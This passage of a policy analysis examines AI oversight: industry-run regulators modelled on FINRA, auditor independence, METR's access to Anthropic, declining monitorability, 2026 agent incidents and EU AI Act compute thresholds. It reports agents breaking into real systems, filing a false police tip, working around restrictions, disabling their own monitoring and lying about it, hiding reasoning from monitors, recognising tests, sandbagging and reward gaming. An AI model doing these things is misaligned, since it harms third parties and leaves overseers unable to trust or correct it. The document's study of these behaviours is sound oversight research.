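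Neither plan has made much visible progress. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, officials circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but the effort stalled. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing a body of their own, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the idea. Constantin (2026) noted in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that government would run neither of the models then under consideration.

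The Joint Commitment, which followed on 29 September, leaves each company to hire its own external auditor. According to Thomas, Hassabis had told Axios that the new body should be running before the end of the year. In early December there was no public sign that anyone had set up either version.

### How FINRA works, and what the courts have said

Both plans are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. A firm that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA and pay its fees.

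FINRA combines three jobs. It monitors its members by watching trading data for signs of manipulation and sending examiners into firms, more often where the risk is higher. It writes rules, which the SEC must approve and can add to or delete. It disciplines firms and individual brokers, whom it can fine, suspend or expel. A broker who loses before a FINRA hearing panel can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.

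FINRA's record on discipline is mixed. Kahn quotes a former head of enforcement who thought FINRA's fines were too low and said some large firms found it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities lawyers, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. That count may be too high, since SLCG's clients may benefit from a long list of suspect brokers, but even a sceptical reader would expect FINRA to have restricted at least one firm.

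The courts have started to limit what FINRA can do by itself. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help exercise government power only if a public agency stays in charge. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because expulsion could destroy the firm before that review. The court did not settle Alpine's broader claim that the Constitution's rules for appointing government officers apply to FINRA's staff. Other brokers have argued that the Supreme Court's *Jarkesy* ruling on jury trials also applies to FINRA's fines.

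Horse racing has a newer body of the same type, and its history in the courts shows that whether such a body is constitutional can depend heavily on the details of its statute. In 2022 another appeals court struck down the law authorizing it because the Federal Trade Commission couldn't change the body's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. Appeals courts then disagreed about whether the body's enforcement powers were constitutional.

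A private AI body that blocked a release could cost a developer billions before anyone in government had considered the case, which is very close to what troubled the judges in *Alpine*. The safest design would probably give an official a few days to confirm or lift each block. That review would be a formality if the official couldn't follow the evidence, so government would still need some good experts, though fewer than if it did all the testing.

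### Five objections from the Council on Foreign Relations

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy consider a FINRA-style body a reasonable idea that bad design could ruin. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST, the federal standards agency, so both know the government's side of the problem well. The three raise five questions.

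The first concern is the examiners' independence from the AI companies. Nguyen and colleagues see the credit-rating business as the nearest parallel to AI companies paying their own evaluators. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and the agencies gave top marks to many mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. FINRA's majority of public governors helps, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that these governors may develop conflicts of interest over time. Thomas would require every new independent governor to win majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. This is meant to find people whom the companies respect, but it seems a large concession, because it also lets the companies veto anyone they expect to be tough.

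Secrecy is a harder problem for AI examiners than for brokerage examiners, because an AI evaluation might produce instructions for a weapon. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. If intelligence agencies took over the body to protect it, outsiders could no longer check its work. Nguyen and colleagues would publish plain ratings, give detailed findings to the developer alone, and classify only the details of dangerous capabilities. They want these categories settled before the first alarming result, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

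The body's legitimacy depends partly on foreign governments, and those in Europe and Asia may not accept verdicts from a body that American companies pay for. It also depends on what the body measures. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google, by proposing a regulator for a few national-security dangers, is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protect money for studying effects on things such as privacy. Ball would exclude such issues by law to keep the commission's task from growing. Ball's approach seems better for a body that can block a release, because every extra goal gives somebody another reason to block one. Other agencies can study jobs and privacy without having the power to block releases.

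Nguyen and colleagues write that evaluators currently see what each company chooses to show them, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. They propose a multi-year contract that ties a company's funding to access, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it can't quietly withdraw either one. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes something much weaker, an annual audit in which the auditor reads a predefined set of documents. The company could correct problems before the auditor finished the report, which would then go to the new regulator in confidence. The auditor would probably miss an engineer's decision to make a safety monitor less sensitive, unless one of those documents mentioned it.

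Measurement may be the most serious difficulty. Models improve until benchmarks no longer measure their abilities well, test results lack reliable error bars, and a certificate is of little use if the developer changes the model the following week. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model, and admit that early results are provisional. That is honest, but it makes the idea less attractive, because a hospital can't use a certificate for good processes to judge whether the model it is buying is safe.

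Graham Steele (2026) doubts that better design is enough. Drawing on the history of financial crises, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* argues that a self-regulatory organisation could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. The *Alpine* ruling supports the same limit, at least for the most drastic decisions.

### The argument over Ball's bargain

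Ball's framework has its own problem, which is that a developer will join only if it expects certification to save it more in lawsuits than certification costs. Suppose certification costs a company $50 million a year and would prevent a $3 billion judgment that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The protection is worth $30 million a year, so the company stays out. If the chance were 2%, the protection would be worth $60 million and the company would join.

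Anton Leicht admires the proposal but objects, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, that this incentive fails when it matters most. A developer that believes its next model will transform the world may not care much about a lawsuit several years later, and nothing obliges it to stay in the scheme. If it left, government would have to step in and would need its own experts. But politicians might have seen no reason to keep those experts if private bodies had handled the everyday work for years.

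Leicht also worries about secrecy. A government could exempt favoured developers by arguing that their models were too sensitive for private examiners, and leave other developers to pay for certification. If it instead required examiners to have expensive security, few could afford to enter the market, and officials could in effect choose which ones survived.

Leicht's last criticism is that the scheme would give legislators less reason to reform liability law, because it works only while companies fear being sued. Ball regards that law as close to random, and Leicht quotes Ball's reply that he "rejects the casino". Leicht answers that the scheme would leave the law in place for AI companies that stay outside the scheme and for every new industry without a similar deal.

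Leicht is right about all three, but they count mostly against voluntary certification. A law that required every frontier developer to pass an outside examination would keep the private expertise and wouldn't depend on companies fearing lawsuits. MONITOR takes this approach and leaves final approval to government. Ball would probably object that this brings back the central regulator his scheme is meant to avoid.

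Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, commented on Ball's draft, and Ball replied to some of the comments. In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, Brundage found the idea appealing in many ways and described the exchange as unfinished. He wasn't sure he still agreed with all of his own criticisms after reading Ball's replies, so the dialogue doesn't settle much for either side.

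### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an examiner comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system for two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

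The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 of these, chosen at random, into the new system and left the rest in the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting plants choose their own. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors with more accurate readings earned more.

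Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust from smokestacks. Repeat visits found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, so the auditors apparently knew what results their clients needed.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems became more honest only under the new one, which suggests that the problem was their incentives rather than a lack of skill. The plants also cut their emissions by a modest average of about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted most.

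Much of this applies to AI. An auditor that hopes a developer will rehire it has the same reason to please its client as the auditors in Gujarat had, and the Joint Commitment lets each company choose and pay its own auditor. AI auditors may have more valuable reputations to protect than the Gujarat auditors did, but the credit-rating agencies had valuable reputations too and still gave inflated ratings to the securities of issuers who paid them.

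The comparison is weaker in other places. A second team can remeasure a smokestack or rerun a hacking test and compare the results, but it can't as easily repeat a judgement that a company's managers take safety seriously. The Gujarat regulator also received the audits and could punish or even close a plant, which is presumably why accurate reports led to cleaner air. Under the Joint Commitment, by contrast, the findings go to a committee of the company's own board.

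The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A scheme that pays AI auditors from a common pool but still lets developers choose them would copy only part of what worked. Random assignment also has a drawback, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Assigning auditors by lottery for three years at a time would preserve some of that knowledge without giving them a reason to please the developer.

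### Who should pay AI auditors

Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies fund shared testing equipment and software that every evaluator uses, but not the work of deciding what "safe" means. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations.

Thomas would charge the firms that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This would give each AI developer less influence over the budget, and foreign developers whose models run on American computers would also contribute. The charge could be small. A body with 200 engineers at $1 million each and another $300 million for computing would need $500 million a year. If customers spent $250 billion a year on the computing covered, the charge would be 0.2% of their spending.

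Under both schemes, AI companies pay much of the cost, directly or through higher prices. The Gujarat results suggest that who pays matters less than whether a company can choose its auditor or cut the fee after a bad report. The six companies in the Joint Commitment could test this without waiting for Congress by paying into a common fund, letting CAISI draw their auditors by lot from a list of qualified firms, and hiring a second team to repeat a sample of the tests.

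## Whether an overseer can see enough

Even an auditor that the company neither chose nor pays can report only what it can see. California's disclosure law depends on someone being able to tell an honest summary of risks from a misleading one. Licensing depends on testers recognising a dangerous model, and supervision depends on the company's records showing when something has changed. In 2026, outsiders got an unusually close look inside a leading AI company, while a series of accidents showed how much AI companies had failed to notice about their own systems.

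### Who controls each source of information

An outside body has six main ways to learn about a model and the company that trained it.

| Source | Who controls access | What an outsider may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | The developer, which supplies the model and sets the dates | Models that stay inside the company; behaviour that appears only outside tests |
| Internal documents | The developer, unless an agency or court can demand them | Anything that nobody wrote down |
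| Logs of what models did | Whoever ran the model, usually the developer | A few bad runs among hundreds of millions of ordinary ones |
| Interviews | The developer, unless an agency can compel testimony | Answers to questions that nobody thought to ask |
| Incident reports | The developer, until a law such as SB 53 requires one | Events that the developer hasn't noticed or the law doesn't list |
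| Whistleblowers | The employee, who may be risking a career | Problems that no employee has recognised |

Some officials can already override the developer's control. On 26 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). But a consumer protection agency is better placed to ask about misleading safety claims than about a model that no customer has used.

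The terms of voluntary access vary a lot, even between the same two organisations. METR, a non-profit evaluator funded by donations, examined Anthropic's work several times in 2026. To check Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days, Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on an internal company report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

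A company's veto over publication makes a favourable review less informative, because readers can't tell whether the company would have allowed a hostile one. There is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

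Logs give an overseer the most information, but they are also the hardest source to use. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during tests, and found four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Reading that many transcripts at one a minute, without sleeping, would take a person more than 900 years. Sampling wouldn't help much either, because if each case had involved a single transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four. An overseer who wants to find rare events therefore needs permission to run its own automated searches over all the logs, which is a much bigger request than asking to see some examples.

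### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Any overseer would want to know this, because a company whose models help build their successors could get much further ahead between inspections. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

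Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received from Anthropic: data on the main stages of training and the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's performance. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that METR neither asked for nor got direct access to the unreleased models.

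Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In METR's main analysis, an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had during that earlier period. Other analyses of the same scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

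METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true rate of progress were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one. At 1.3, a year of work brings about sixteen months of progress at the old pace, and at 3 it brings three years. That is a very wide range for an evaluator with this much access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too. METR had seen the evidence, so secrecy can't explain the range.

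The public saw much less. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. It said it did so because the material "could accelerate other AI developers." METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly which conclusions rest on evidence they can't check.

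Other limits came from the relationship between the two organisations. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this, and added that criticising redactions might affect its access to companies. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would risk less by publishing such criticism.

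METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Brinsa recounts that in August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

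Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI plausibly caused it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but saw only the public version of the assessment, interpreted it as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models.

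The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, and nobody has shown that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. But a reader of the public report would have thought the threshold was further away than the company's staff did. So would officials who rely on published summaries, as California's largely do.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), calling the material "highly commercially sensitive" and accepting that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better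 argument, because fear of rivals reading the report is no reason to keep it from officials who would hold it in confidence. A parliamentary committee may be a risky place to store trade secrets, but Anthropic could show them to specialists at the AI Security Institute, who already handle unreleased models.

### Models that are getting harder to monitor

Access to a company's records helps an overseer only if the overseer can tell from them what the company's models are doing. *Technical primer* (2026), from Britain's AISI, defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Developers typically use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning.

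AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to summarise how audits, monitoring and investigations might become less effective. The institute then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

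AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives the results in more detail. Recent models can solve much harder problems than earlier ones without writing out their reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent ones more often did so without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute found that other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

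These tests measured what models can do when instructed, so they don't show how often models hide anything in ordinary use. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 adds in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the developer had switched off one model's safeguards, and that the model still refused to take part in most runs. Monitors also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. If the trend continues, a right to read a company's logs will be less useful in a few years.

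Tests are also weakened when a model recognises them and behaves differently, as it may. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Suppose a model would break its instructions in 2% of real tasks, but recognises four in five tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 test runs, examiners would see 4 violations instead of 20, and would estimate the violation rate at a fifth of its true value.

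A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, and it may then do harm if it behaves well only when it believes the stakes are real. In the four cases that Anthropic found in its transcripts, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. The Next Web reports that one model attacked a real company's website in four runs.

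### How long it took to find out

The accidents of 2026 show roughly how quickly companies notice trouble and report it. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore. People familiar with the investigation told reporters that OpenAI had not noticed the break-in for a week, by which time others had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it (iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

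An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal without authorisation. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page dates this to 18 June, but the Australian government didn't hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

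On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

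| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When it told outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Over several days, before 21 July | About a week late, according to iTnews | The public on 21 July |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | The Australian government in September |
| Claude submits a false police tip | July | Within the next two months | The police after about two months; the public on 9 October |
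| OpenAI's 19 published cases | Mostly May and June | Unclear for most | The public, in batches up to 16 October |

The Medicare delay was at least 75 days and at most 104. On 24 July, five weeks after the agent entered the portal, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, published a notice warning businesses about OpenAI's agents. The notice covered the Hugging Face break-in, which the agency knew of because OpenAI had announced it. The government still did not know that one of OpenAI's agents had entered a Medicare system. The agency also explained that the Hugging Face test had used an internal prototype alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, so a check of finished models before release might have missed part of the system that did the damage.

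Every delay combines the time a company takes to notice an event with the time it takes to tell anyone, and the two have different causes. OpenAI seems to have been slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in. It is much less clear whether the Medicare delay came from slow detection or slow disclosure, and a legislature ought to respond differently to each.

Outside examiners had the same trouble. All four cases in Anthropic's transcripts came from evaluations that one outside partner had built. In August the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor evaluations while they ran. If a government institute with some of the best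 testers in the world wasn't watching its own tests live, a new agency shouldn't expect to do better at first.

Faster detection is possible for familiar kinds of trouble. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now uses software that spots a model trying to leave its test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. But agents can also damage the monitoring itself. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI had described two such cases on 20 October, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring and one of them then falsely denied it.

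### Compulsory access, or limits that need less of it

One response is to make access and reporting compulsory. Anthropic has refused to show a parliamentary committee its evidence about the pace of its research, and a statute could require the company to show that evidence to a regulator in confidence. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

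Forcing companies to share information works less well when they haven't noticed the problem themselves, so a reporting duty would need to come with duties to keep logs and search them. The reporting duty also has to cover the right events. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency that runs Medicare payments had no legal authority to make outside firms share information about certain breaches. An auditor recommended a duty to report incidents involving Medicare identifiers, but a break-in to a statistics portal might not involve any identifiers, in which case the duty wouldn't cover it.

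The other response is to set limits that work even when nobody is watching. After its October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An agent with no connection can't send the police a false tip, whatever its aims and however well it hides its reasoning. But examiners also learn less about what a model could do when it is offline. The AI Security Institute had given its agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker.

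Limits need checking too. Anthropic's four cases happened because an environment that was supposed to be sealed wasn't. But inspectors can check whether a computer is connected to the internet far more easily than whether a model would misuse the connection, and a model's ability to recognise tests doesn't affect the first check.

Not every limit is this easy to check. White's letter mentions that Anthropic's chief executive wants a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. If the law set that limit at twice the old pace, METR's analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores couldn't show whether the company was complying, because its estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times that pace. Enforcing a speed limit would require better measurement than anyone has yet managed, even with the company's help.

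The 2026 evidence therefore supports compulsory access where companies withhold what they know, as with METR's redacted findings, and simple physical limits where the companies don't know either, as with agents loose on the internet. The AI Security Institute has so far asked for neither. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute warned that progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to oversee their systems, but said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

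### Measuring what overseers miss

Governments could test evaluators by planting faults for them to find. A developer might lower a monitor's sensitivity, alter some test records and train a model to underperform on purpose. Several teams would then look for problems without knowing how many there were. Some teams would get the usual few weeks with a model, and others would get full access to documents, logs and staff. If full access raised the share of faults found from 30% to 90%, the case for compulsory access would be very strong. If both groups found about 30%, legislators would do better to rely on limits.

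The AI Security Institute has done something similar on a small scale. Its December 2025 auditing game tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Future trials would need many planted faults to measure success rates precisely. A team that found 14 out of 20 would score 70%, but its true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 48% to 86%.

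Officials can also estimate how many problems evaluators miss without planting any, by having two teams search independently. Suppose one team finds 12 real problems, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so its 10 are probably about half of all the problems, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about 4 that both missed. This estimate is too low if some problems are hard for everyone to find, which seems likely for models that hide their reasoning.

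This method would suit exercises that already take place. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found several. It adds that OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its working systems, though METR hasn't verified this. A second team working separately would have given some idea of how many weaknesses remained.

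Comparing voluntary with compulsory incident reports is harder, because a rise in reports might mean more accidents or more honesty. A better method would be to take incidents that victims, police or security firms discovered independently, and check what share the developer had already reported and how quickly. If compulsory reporting raised that share, the duty would be working. If companies still took just as long to notice incidents, they would also need better monitoring. California's first public summaries, due from January 2027, will help little with this comparison, since most of the 2026 incidents probably fall outside the law's list.

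## Whether written rules can keep pace with AI

Compulsory access and limits on AI companies both require legislation, and a common objection is that AI will soon make any such law outdated. The best test so far is the European Union's AI Act, which has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, both monitors the companies that make these models and enforces the rules.

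### Five years from proposal to enforcement

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it mostly had in mind software with a single job, such as sorting job applications. The member states' governments agreed on their position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Negotiators then worked out a chapter on general-purpose models and reached a deal in December 2023. European Sources Online records that the European Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the governments did so on 21 May.

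The duties for these models began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission explains that developers then had a year to comply before its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU therefore could not punish the developer of such a model until 44 months after the release of ChatGPT. Nearly 32 of those months came after negotiators had settled the text, much longer than the 18 months in the SAFE AI Act.

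The EU also amended the act just before enforcement began. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the change to 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, by a year or more, but kept the dates for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The high-risk rules were still current, but companies lacked the detailed standards they needed to follow them.

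### What the act demands of the largest models

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their unusual capabilities could cause large-scale damage, for example to public health or security.

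A model falls into the stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. EU law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*.

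Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the extra duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The act doesn't name a test or state how much risk is too much.

A Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from developers and others, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, decide in advance which levels of risk would require more safeguards, and send the AI Office a report on each new model. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed, though Meta publicly refused in July 2025.

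Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that neither follow an approved code nor meet a European technical standard must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying, according to the rule as reproduced by activeMind.legal. Signatories can rely on the code, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption that they have complied with the act. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to extend the code to the whole industry through a further legal act.

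The Commission's powers, which the AI Office mostly exercises for it, increase in severity.

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are insufficient, or if the act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and ask for access, including to source code.
3. It can request changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* page includes extra safeguards where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
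4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

Although the third power is called a request, a company that ignores one can be fined. Before making a request, officials may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

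Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $138 million based on its 2025 revenue, which a leaked prospectus put at $4.6 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A decision in 2027 would probably use 2026 revenue instead.

The AI Office therefore comes close to being a supervisor, since it can see internal papers and has discretion over how to respond. But its staff don't work alongside the developers' employees, as Wills would like, and companies don't need its approval to release a model. It gets most of its information from documents that companies send.

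### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵? |
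|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hypothetical model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Small hypothetical model | 30 billion | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

The large model would be subject to the stricter duties in Europe but fall below the threshold in California. The small one would have to be trained on about 56 trillion tokens to cross the European threshold. Its developer would still have to meet the ordinary documentation duties, because the Commission treats about 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

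DeepSeek-V3 shows why the compute threshold can mislead. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released the model in December 2024 with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matched several leading American models, though it was trained with about a third of the compute that triggers the European presumption.

If better methods cut the training compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026. A model can also solve harder problems without more training compute if it reasons for longer before answering, or if somebody connects it to a web browser and a code editor.

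The act allows for these errors in both directions. The Commission can move a model that falls below the threshold into the stricter class, on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists criteria the Commission may consider, including a model's size, its benchmark results and its reach in the European market. The developer of a model above the threshold may argue that the model is harmless despite its size. The Commission must also update the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but the figure was still 10²⁵ in the text of July 2026.

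These corrections work better for models above the threshold than for those below it. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, but the Commission has to find dangerous models below it by itself. It will probably notice a popular chatbot, but it could miss a small model that is unusually good at designing viruses, because such a model may have few users and no publicity.

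Later changes to a model create another gap in the rules. Freshfields describes a rule of thumb under which a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't estimate the original compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. Removing the safeguards from a published model takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so it would fall below the cutoff.

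### The governance misspecification problem

Such thresholds can go wrong through "governance misspecification." *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, applies the term to a legal rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. The paper borrows the idea from AI research. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for winning. The agent drove in circles to collect the same bonuses over and over, crashing into other boats, and never finished the race.

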